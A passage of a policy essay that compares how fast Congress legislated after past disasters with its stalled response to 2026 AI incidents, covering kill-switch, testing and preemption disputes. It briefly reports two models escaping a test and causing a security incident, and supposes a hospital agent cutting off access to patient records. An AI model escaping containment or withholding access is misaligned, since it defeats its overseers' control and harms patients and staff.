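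Her account is partisan, but the unanimous committee vote is hard to dismiss. If Reid had brought that bill to the floor, Republicans could have blocked it only by obstructing a text that their own members had just approved. He didn't, so nobody knows whether they would have. The bill he chose instead divided his own party as well as the Senate. Congress could still act quickly on measures nobody opposed. In June, it took six days to pass a law letting the Coast Guard draw more money from the existing oil spill fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress*.

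Two years after the explosion, former members of the presidential commission on the spill gave Congress a D for enacting nothing in response, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). They raised the grade to a D+ in 2013, after Congress had directed billions of dollars in fines to restoring the Gulf coast. *Former spill commissioners have 'major concern' with Congress' inaction* (Taylor, 2013) reports that Congress had still not acted on their proposals for preventing another spill.

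The larger spill led to less legislation, so size doesn't explain these outcomes. Mulkern's sources offered several other explanations. Oil companies supported the 1990 act and fought the 2010 bill. Bush wanted an environmental record for his reelection campaign, while Republican leaders in 2010 saw more to gain from attacking environmentalists. Pictures of oiled birds and otters on Alaska's wild coast alarmed the public more than a slick spread across the Gulf. The Obama administration had also reorganized the drilling agency on its own authority, which probably made a new law seem less urgent.

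### Two school shootings

A gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook on December 14, 2012. Four months later, on April 17, the Senate voted on an amendment by Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, that would have required background checks for gun sales online and at gun shows. The vote was 54 to 46, six short of the 60 it needed. One of the 46 was Reid, who supported the amendment but voted no as a procedural formality (Washington Times, 2013).

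PBS's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) reported that some rural-state Democrats also opposed the amendment, but they did not decide the outcome. With the votes of the four who opposed it and Reid's, the amendment would still have had only 59, one short, because 41 of the 45 Republicans were against it. Most of those Republicans had opposed gun control for their whole careers, so they disagreed with the content. But Toomey later said that some in his party had not wanted to be seen helping President Obama do something he wanted. If even one of them would have voted yes under a different president, partisan obstruction was enough to defeat the amendment.

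The school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, happened on May 24, 2022, ten days after a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, New York. The Texas Tribune's *How John Cornyn and the U.S. Senate defied 26 years of inaction* (2022) describes how four senators wrote a law in a month. Two days after the Uvalde shooting, Democrats Chris Murphy and Kyrsten Sinema met Republicans John Cornyn and Thom Tillis. The Republicans immediately ruled out raising the age for buying rifles, a mandatory waiting period, a ban on any type of weapon, and a federal "red flag" law, which would let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. The four then considered the remaining proposals, most of which came from earlier failed negotiations. The year before, Murphy and Cornyn had discussed which sellers must run background checks. In 2019, other senators had worked on grants for states with red flag laws and on keeping guns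 from people who had abused a dating partner.

They also gave themselves a deadline of June 23, when the Senate would leave for a two-week recess. Gun-control groups believed that the four-month delay after Sandy Hook had doomed gun legislation then. "Too much time elapsed," said John Feinblatt, who ran the largest of them, Everytown for Gun Safety. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, stayed silent during the talks and objected later. On June 23, the Senate voted 65 to 34 to end debate, according to Ballotpedia's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022*, and passed the bill 65 to 33. The House passed it the next day, 234 to 193, on a mostly party-line vote (Fram 2022, *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades*).

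Both party leaders allowed a compromise, which they had often refused to do before. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, could have held a doomed vote on universal background checks and used it against Republicans in the midterm elections. Instead, he gave Murphy a few weeks to negotiate. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had discouraged his party from supporting Obama's proposals because doing so would make Democrats look reasonable. The Conversation's *Gun reform finally passed Congress after almost three decades of failure* argues that in 2022 he thought his own party needed to look reasonable, because control of the Senate depended on suburban voters. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted yes, only two were running for reelection that year, and four were retiring.

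The two votes are not fully comparable, however, because the bills were different. The 2022 law left out the checks on private sales that the Senate had rejected in 2013, even though 89 percent of the public supported universal background checks in a poll that The Conversation cites. It added scrutiny for buyers under 21, closed part of the gap that let some abusive partners buy guns, and provided $11 billion for mental health services. Senator Cornyn's office says most of the money has gone to programs such as mental health and school safety. Congress acted quickly, but many gun-control supporters would call the law weak.

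*Passing The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act* (Lohrmann, 2025) compares Uvalde with five other mass shootings and points to the age and number of the victims and the timing of the election as reasons Congress passed a law after Uvalde. The victims' age and number can't explain why Sandy Hook didn't lead to a federal law, because more children died there and they were younger. The timing of the election might, because Sandy Hook happened a month after an election and Uvalde happened five months before one.

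### What was already on the shelf after September 11

Congress passed several laws in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, some much faster than others. The USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of surveillance and criminal investigation, became law 45 days after the attacks. The House passed the final text 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1. Birkland says the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. Several of the surveillance powers had an expiry date, like the powers in the 2008 rescue.

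The Patriot Act passed before anyone had investigated how the attacks succeeded. Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than a year after the attacks, and its report came out in 2004. Birkland found that in aviation security, too, the attacks revived a wide range of existing proposals instead of concentrating attention on cockpit doors and passenger screening, the two weaknesses the hijackers had used. An airport security law did deal with both, but it was not enacted until 69 days after the attacks. The Senate had passed a version unanimously in October, but House Republicans wanted private companies to keep doing the screening, and the two chambers needed another five weeks to agree that the screeners would be federal employees.

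A similar argument held up the Department of Homeland Security for much longer. Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator, proposed a department in October 2001. President George W. Bush resisted the idea until June 2002, then asked for a department whose managers could hire, fire and reassign staff more freely than ordinary civil service and union rules allowed. Senate Democrats objected, and the Senate failed several times that autumn to end debate, although almost every senator wanted a department of some kind. Republicans campaigned on the delay and won control of the Senate in November. Max Cleland of Georgia, a Democrat and a disabled veteran, lost his seat after advertisements attacked his votes on the bill. Two weeks after the election, the Senate passed the bill 90 to 9, with most of the staffing powers Bush wanted.

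It's hard to say which party was obstructing the other. Democrats had long-standing reasons to defend the unions, and Republicans had a good campaign issue for as long as the dispute lasted. The attacks had made the department popular but had not changed either party's views on federal employees, so the bill's provisions on those employees caused the delay.

### When regulators did not wait

A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes, according to the newsletter The Option Space. President Carter appointed a commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own inspection body by the end of the year. Congress passed no major standalone law about the accident, but it added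 emergency-planning conditions to the regulator's 1980 authorization bill.

Birkland noticed that the nuclear industry responded to its accident quite differently from how the oil industry responded to the Exxon Valdez spill ten years later. Oil companies appeared before Congress less often than they had before the spill, and tried to talk about spills in general. Nuclear companies came forward to discuss their accident. Because it had left no visible damage, they could describe it as proof that redundant safety systems work. An AI developer could make the same argument about any warning shot that ended without much harm, for instance if the faulty hospital agent had restored access to patient records when staff told it to.

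In March 2023 regulators responded to two bank failures before Congress could act. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed on Friday, March 10. Signature Bank failed two days later. That Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation promised to cover every deposit at both banks, including amounts above the $250,000 insurance limit. They relied on an exception for threats to the whole financial system that Congress had put into a 1991 law. The Federal Reserve also opened a new lending program for other banks. Both actions used standing authority, which Congress grants before a crisis for officials to use when a stated condition is met.

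Once the panic was contained, the parties argued over its cause. Many Democrats blamed a 2018 law that had loosened the rules for banks of that size, while many Republicans blamed the bank's managers and lax supervisors. A Senate committee voted 21 to 2 for a bill to recover pay from executives of failed banks, but the full Senate did not vote on it in that Congress.

Regulators can't always make up for inaction by Congress. After a gunman used bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, Congress passed no ban. Unlike the bank regulators, the federal firearms agency had no clause written for its situation, so it reinterpreted an old law to prohibit the devices. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2024.

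### How long each response took

The table shows the number of days from the event to the president's signature. For COVID-19, the count starts with the declaration of a national emergency on March 13, 2020, since a pandemic has no single starting day.

| Event | Days to enactment | Type of measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no separate law | Regulator's own rules | none | none |
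| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 512 | Liability, cleanup fund, tanker standards | 360–0 | 99–0 |
| September 11, 2001 (Patriot Act) | 45 | Surveillance and criminal law | 357–66 | 98–1 |
| September 11, 2001 (airport security) | 69 | Federal screeners | 410–9 | voice vote |
| September 11, 2001 (Homeland Security) | 440 | New department | no recorded final vote | 90–9 |
| Lehman bankruptcy, 2008 | 18 | Money and temporary powers | 263–171 | 74–25 |
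| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | no drilling safety law | Liability and drilling rules | 209–193 | no vote |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | no law | Background checks | no vote | 54–46, needed 60 |
| COVID-19 emergency, 2020 | 14 | Relief money | voice vote | 96–0 |
| Uvalde, 2022 | 32 | Grants and narrow gun rules | 234–193 | 65–33 |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | no law | Existing powers | none | none |

All the laws that took less than 50 days gave officials money or powers, or added modest restrictions to a large package of grants. The Oil Pollution Act, which put heavy and lasting obligations on an industry, took nearly a year and a half even with no recorded opposition at the end, and Dodd-Frank took longer.

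### Why similar disasters ended differently

Having a draft ready clearly helps Congress act quickly. The Patriot Act, the Uvalde law and a smaller 2018 gun law all came largely from proposals that had already been written and debated. The 2018 law began as a bill that Cornyn and Murphy introduced after a church shooting in Texas in November 2017, to improve the records in the background check system. The Hill's *How the Senate broke through 30 years of gridlock* calls it a relatively modest fix. The bill stalled until a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. Congress then attached it to a spending bill, which became law 37 days after the shooting.

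Having a bill drafted isn't enough, though. The oil spill bill sat in Congress for 14 years, and the Senate had a finished background check proposal in 2013. In both cases the obstacle was a disagreement that more drafting could not resolve.

The importance of a clear cause is harder to judge. Everyone knew who had spilled the oil in Alaska, which made it easy to agree that spillers should pay. People blame school shootings on many things, including guns, mental illness, video games and bad parenting. Birkland found that after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, members of Congress discussed most of these but passed laws only on tougher criminal penalties and money for school security. He also suggests that clarity can make agreement harder, because vagueness leaves room for compromise and a group that sees exactly which of its interests is under threat may resist more strongly. The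 Patriot Act passed with hardly any agreement about how the September 11 plot had succeeded. A clear cause is probably most useful when a law has to make somebody in particular pay.

Organized opposition mattered more. The oil industry accepted the 1990 law but fought the 2010 bill. The National Rifle Association worked hard against the 2013 amendment but held back in 2022 until the bill's text was released. The opponents' restraint may have helped the 1990 and 2022 laws pass, or the bills may have been too mild to provoke them. In the gun case, both were surely true to some extent, since Republicans had ruled out the measures the association feared most before the talks began.

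Whether the remedy splits the parties seems to matter most. The dispute over preempting state oil spill laws had been between the House and the Senate, not between the parties, so once the spills made delay embarrassing, the House could give way without handing the other party a victory. Unlimited liability in 2010, background checks in 2013 and staff rules in 2002 all involved older party disputes, and each caused a stalemate. These are only a handful of cases, and the four conditions tend to occur together, so nobody could confidently separate their effects.

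The record suggests splitting the hypothetical hospital bill. A duty to report serious incidents could be like the provisions that Cornyn and Murphy reused, especially if members of both parties had already sponsored it. The power to order a model out of service is more like the damages cap in 2010, because it would give the industry a reason to organize and might divide the majority. If supporters insisted on putting both in one bill, opposition to that power could block the reporting duty too.

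### Disasters that nobody remembers

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in the journal *Natural Resources and Environment*, describes a familiar pattern of environmental crisis followed by legislation and gives three examples. Love Canal led to Superfund, the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, led to a law on emergency planning, and the Exxon Valdez led to the Oil Pollution Act. All three are accurate, but the list traces laws back to their causes, so it could not include a disaster that led to no law.

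A list that started with disasters would be less encouraging. Between 1976 and 2010, the Argo Merchant, Amoco Cadiz, Ixtoc I, Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon caused major oil spills, and one of the five led to a comprehensive American law. Without the Amoco Cadiz and Ixtoc I, which were foreign accidents, the figure is one in three. Of the six mass shootings that Lohrmann compared, only Uvalde led to a major gun law, or two of the six did if the 2018 fix counts for Parkland. State legislatures respond more often, but not always in the way victims' families ask for. Firstpost's *After mass shootings like Uvalde, national gun control fails* found that states often loosen their gun laws after a mass shooting.

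The size of the error depends on how much more easily people recall the disasters that changed the law. Suppose Congress passed a significant law after 8 of 40 serious disasters, a rate of 20 percent. Someone estimating the rate from memory recalls all 8, because textbooks and anniversaries mention them, but only 4 of the other 32, and so estimates 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. In general, the estimate is p / (p + r(1 − p)), where p is the true rate and r is the chance of recalling a disaster without a law divided by the chance of recalling one with a law. In this example r is one eighth, but even if r were one half, the estimate would be 33 percent.

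The problem is worse for anyone who needs a law soon. If 2 of the 8 laws passed within two months, the true chance of a quick law is 2 in 40, or 5 percent, but someone relying on memory would estimate 2 in 12, or 17 percent. People also tend to think of the Patriot Act before the Homeland Security Act, although both followed the September 11 attacks.

The definition of a focusing event can introduce the same bias. If researchers use the term only for events that visibly changed the agenda, they will find that focusing events change the agenda. This is why Birkland's word "potential" matters. To estimate fairly how often disasters lead Congress to act, researchers have to choose the disasters by deaths or damage before looking at what Congress did.

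A list of disasters without laws will also include some that needed no new law, such as the bank failures of 2023. Counting those against Congress causes the opposite error, making its record look worse than it is. If 10 of the 32 in the example needed no new law, Congress would have passed a law after 8 of the 30 disasters that called for one. That is 27 percent, which is higher than 20 percent but still much lower than 67 percent.

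## How Congress responded to the AI incidents of 2026

As of early December 2026, that year's AI incidents had not led to a federal law, though one may still follow. House members introduced the main AI safety bill on July 23, so it was only 134 days old on December 4, while the Oil Pollution Act took 512 days to become law. But senators tried twice in September to pass an AI bill immediately, and each time a single colleague blocked it.

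### Quick bills in July

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The bill would require the most powerful models to have a way for people to shut them down.

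On July 23 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, two from each party. It would make the largest developers publish their plans for managing risk, including the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released seven weeks earlier. The bill appeared quickly because, as with the Patriot Act, most of its text existed before the incident.

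House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, including one on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Congress had little earlier AI legislation to build on. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted AI law as of June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

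### Alarm in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current and former employees of the two companies also went public with their fears. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. They wrote that the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm AI agents could do.

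On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that AI companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

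On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. Kennedy deliberately kept the bill narrow. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, quoted his view that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the lame-duck session between the elections and the start of the next Congress.

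Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the AI "kill switch" bill with a single objection. He argued that such an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

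Meanwhile, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a more ambitious bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go.

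The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", an obligation on developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers were taking those steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. On September 15 Thune told reporters that he thought the bill was the right approach but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". By September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks had reached a standstill. In Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Cruz said he was frustrated that the committee could not take up a bill before the lame duck.

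That same day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set binding technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that any federal standard had to address the "patchwork" of state laws. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the fullest account of the exchange.

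While Cruz and Warner argued, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies. Later that day the White House released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord that Trump and the executives had signed. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and lists steps for doing so. It also says it may make sense "over time" to turn those steps into law. Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised "steady hands", but he did not promise legislation.

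Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that if an AI catastrophe struck before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Otherwise, he thought Congress should take up AI in the lame-duck session.

| Attempt | Who stopped it | Reason given | Does it look partisan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House floor votes on AI bills, summer and September | House leaders, who scheduled none | Industry can regulate itself | Hardly, since several had Republican sponsors |
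| Kennedy's kill-switch bill, September 16 | Rand Paul | Too broad, too hasty | No, both are Republicans |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill, September | Nobody in particular | No agreement between the parties | Partly, perhaps |
| Warner's safety board bill, September 29 | Ted Cruz | Too much power for one department, no answer to state laws | Possibly, but his reasons were old ones |

### Were these blocks partisan?

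Paul's objection is very unlikely to have been partisan, since passing the bill would have given the credit to a fellow Republican. He seems to object to federal mandates whoever proposes them. In October he blocked a bipartisan bill on children's online safety, which *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* (Charles, 2026) reported approvingly. In April, according to the text on congress.wiki (2026), a colleague complained on the Senate floor that 99 senators supported another bill and Paul alone was holding it up. The colleague was blocking one of Paul's bills in return and offered to stop if Paul lifted his hold. Paul wasn't holding out for an unrelated concession on Kennedy's bill, since the study committee he proposed in September was on the same subject.

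A single objection blocks only the fast route, though. If Thune had wanted Kennedy's bill, he could have filed for cloture and, with 60 votes, passed it in about a week. Kennedy didn't expect that to happen. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," he said in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul objected publicly, and Republican leaders let his objection stand by not scheduling the bill. The House was also about to leave until after the election, so the bill could not have become law that month even if the Senate had passed it unanimously.

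Cruz's objection is harder to classify. He was a Republican blocking a Democratic bill five weeks before an election, and passing it would have given Democrats a success on that month's main issue. He also complained about the Commerce Department's power, though the draft he was negotiating would have given the commerce secretary considerable power. But he named the changes he wanted, and he had been pressing for one of them, preemption of state laws, for two years. It is also normal for senators to object when asked to pass a bill that no committee has seen.

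Whether Cruz was obstructing depends on how one regards preemption. Unlike a dam project, preemption is part of the bill's subject, because someone has to decide whether a federal AI standard replaces the state ones. Cruz would probably have objected to the same text from a Republican. Some evidence for this is that Republican leaders also didn't hold a vote on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which had a Republican as its first sponsor and would also have created federal testing. The comparison is imperfect because Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have shared the credit.

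Warner may also have had political motives. He must have known that at least one Republican was likely to object, and an objection on the record is useful in an October campaign. Models of blame politics predict requests like his, which force the other side to say no in front of voters. Warner told the Senate that he had stripped the bill down as far as he could and that every member he had talked to wanted to move. He could have been sincere and still have seen the political benefit of an objection.

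Obstruction could have stalled the talks without leaving evidence. Both parties' negotiators said they wanted a bill, and Thune, who controlled the schedule, had helped write it. But Democrats had a reason to wait, because they hoped to win at least one chamber in November and could then write their own bill, as they had done with financial regulation after the 2008 election. Lieu had already suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a select committee on AI if they won the House. This does not prove that anyone slowed the talks for that reason. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed light regulation and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, objections she would have had in any year.

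### The dispute over state laws

Preemption of state laws has divided Congress for longer than any other AI question. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into its budget reconciliation bill. The Senate Commerce Committee worried that the ban would break the Byrd rule, so it rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

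The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The moratorium would also have stopped states from regulating AI while setting no federal rules, so a senator could reject it and still accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules.

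The White House kept pushing to preempt state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, while states kept passing them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Great American AI Act combined a federal framework for the most advanced AI with preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best such framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative" as written. ArcaMax reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

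The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to state laws on AI development and set it for three years, but some Democrats and safety advocates still disliked it. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

This resembles the example of the two senators who could agree on how strict the rules should be but not on preempting state law. The same question stalled the oil spill bill for 14 years, until the House let the states keep their laws. In AI, the advocates of preemption are mostly Republicans, and they treat it as a condition for a federal standard.

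Preemption can't be the whole explanation. Paul's stated objection to Kennedy's bill had nothing to do with state laws. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and he didn't say he was waiting for a better deal on state laws.

### Other reasons why nothing passed

Party conflict explains Congress's response in September 2026 less well than one might expect. Democrats generally wanted heavier rules than Republicans, but members of both parties were "all over the map", according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Most of the proposals with any momentum had sponsors from both parties. The minority party could have filibustered an AI bill, but none came to the floor. The minority was also the party asking for stronger rules, so this was not the usual case of a minority blocking a majority that wants to act.

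Public opinion did not hold Congress back. In mid-September The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported a poll in which a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Roll Call wrote that the public was growing more skeptical of the technology. But public worry alone does not move many votes in Congress, as the failure of universal background checks for gun buyers showed. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026), an Associated Press report, names high prices, the war in Iran and corruption as the concerns that drove the election, and does not mention AI.

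The president's opposition probably mattered more. In 2008 and 2020 the administration had asked for emergency powers, but in September 2026 the president told Republicans there was no emergency. Any Republican leader who scheduled a strong bill would have invited a veto and a public quarrel with Trump a few weeks before an election. Tillis publicly disagreed with the word "hoax", but he was retiring, and even he thought regulation should start with the industry.

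It's difficult to tell how much of the Republican reluctance came from Trump, since Johnson and Paul had their own reasons to distrust regulation. Thune kept working on a bill after the "hoax" post, so Trump's opposition did not settle the question for everyone. The voluntary accord then gave hesitant members a reason they could cite for not legislating, much as the Obama administration's reorganization of the drilling agency had in 2010.

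Industry lobbying has the thinnest evidence of the explanations for September. AI executives had lunch with the president and the Speaker on the day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill, and they very likely said what they wanted. The clearest document is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Circulating a weak bill may reduce support for a strong one, but the draft doesn't show that lobbying changed any vote, and there were no votes in September.

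The recess partly explains the timing. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited the short work period and other priorities when he said he didn't expect a vote. But Congress sets its own recesses, and the senators who wrote the 2022 gun law had used one as a deadline. Leaders in September 2026 treated theirs as a reason to wait. Congress returned after the election but had still not passed an AI safety law by December 4.

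The remaining factor is the size of the harm. The summer's incidents frightened people who follow AI, but most Americans could not point to anything that had happened to them. The Senate can move quickly on AI when the victims are easy to identify. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously, with no objection from Paul. The bill would let the people in such images sue and was then waiting in the House, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The remedy was also narrow and needed no new regulator, so the visible victims may be only part of the reason the bill passed.

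Hawley and Blumenthal thought the summer's events showed that existing policy now produced much worse results, but Trump did not think they showed anything. A bill can fail without any partisan motive if the president and the majority party's leaders believe that little has changed.

What happened in September was probably due mostly to the president's opposition and the dispute over the size of the harm, either of which would have given Republican leaders a reason not to schedule a vote. The most serious negotiation failed over preemption, even among senators who wanted a law. The election also made everyone slower to act and more suspicious.

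### What the election changes

Democrats won both the Senate and the House on November 3. From January 2027 they and the two independents who caucus with them will hold 56 Senate seats, nine more than before. Democrats will also hold about 260 of the 435 House seats.

Democratic leaders, whose party generally favors stricter rules, will then decide what comes to a vote. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. House Democrats can pass an AI bill without any Republican votes if they stay united. In the Senate, supporters will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hawley has called for mandatory testing of AI models before release, and Kennedy wants a kill switch, so they could conceivably be two of the four.

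The Senate will also lose some of its most likely negotiators. Tillis and John Cornyn, the two Republicans who began the talks on the 2022 gun law, are leaving, Tillis by choice and Cornyn because he lost his primary. But Thune, who expects to lead the minority, has been working on AI legislation with Klobuchar since the previous Congress. If Republicans vote as a group, Thune's agreement could bring far more than four votes.

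The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump has promised to use his veto against the Democrats' agenda. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and about 30 House Republicans. The parties in Congress may be closer to passing a law than before, but Congress and the president disagree more.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration by early December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in their emergency powers and main requirements.

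| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to others |

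None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have, and three of its six original backers were Republicans. The revised December version would not, and it had no Republican sponsor, although Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte. The simplest explanation is that Republicans had backed the bill in exchange for preemption. The election may also have made Democrats less willing to make concessions for Republican votes, and Republicans less willing to be seen voting with Democrats. Cantwell has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, so Democrats have yet to settle on a single bill.

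The lame-duck session has produced more drafts and hearings than votes. The bill that Cruz wanted to bring up during the session isn't among the three that Hashim and colleagues describe. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia at length, but their questions were about chips that had reached China. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

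The administration has meanwhile gone further than it indicated in September. A White House task force has given the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write into law what the administration already does. If that is right, Trump may now object less to federal control of AI than to Congress writing the rules, and a bill from a Democratic Congress would test this.

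### How much a mild incident shows

The failures of September are weak evidence about how Congress would respond to a disaster. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Congress would pass a law after a severe AI disaster and that partisan obstruction would stop it even then. After a mild incident, the chance of no law within four months might be 90 percent if the first view is right and 98 percent if the second is. Seeing no law would then raise the observer's probability for the second view only from 50 to 52 percent, because that outcome was likely under both.

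The way the bills failed is modest evidence against the view that partisan obstruction would decide everything. If party advantage had been the main obstacle, most of the resistance should have been between the parties. But one of the two objections came from the sponsor's own party, and the House left Republican bills off the floor. However, partisan obstruction is most tempting when the majority wants a law and the minority can stop it, which was not the case in 2026 but will be from January. An incident in 2027 would therefore be a better test, and the result might be less encouraging.

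The disputes of 2026 would probably return after a severe incident. Negotiators would still have to settle what happens to state laws and how much power the Commerce Department should have. Paul could still refuse unanimous consent, which would delay the bill by about a week even if the other 99 senators wanted to act. Because these obstacles are known, careful drafters could write a bill in advance that avoids some of them.

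The events of September don't show how many senators would change their minds after a catastrophe. Schatz's remark suggests that at least some of them saw a catastrophe as different from the incidents so far. But he was a sponsor of the bill that Cruz had just stopped, and Republican leaders would have had to agree to bring the Senate back. In 2008, members of both parties changed their votes after a fall in the stock market that they could all see. An AI disaster might be just as visible, or its cause might stay in dispute for weeks while investigators worked out whether a model, a hacker or a careless employee was responsible.

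Mild incidents can also change the response to a later one. The incidents of 2026 left Congress with several draft bills and members who have spent months arguing over the details, which should save time. They also led the president to publicly call the danger a hoax. He and the members of his party who agreed with him now have a reason to describe the next incident as a fluke. They could still reverse themselves, but the harm would have to be large enough to make the reversal easy to explain.

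## Where fewer actors can block: parliaments, US states and presidents

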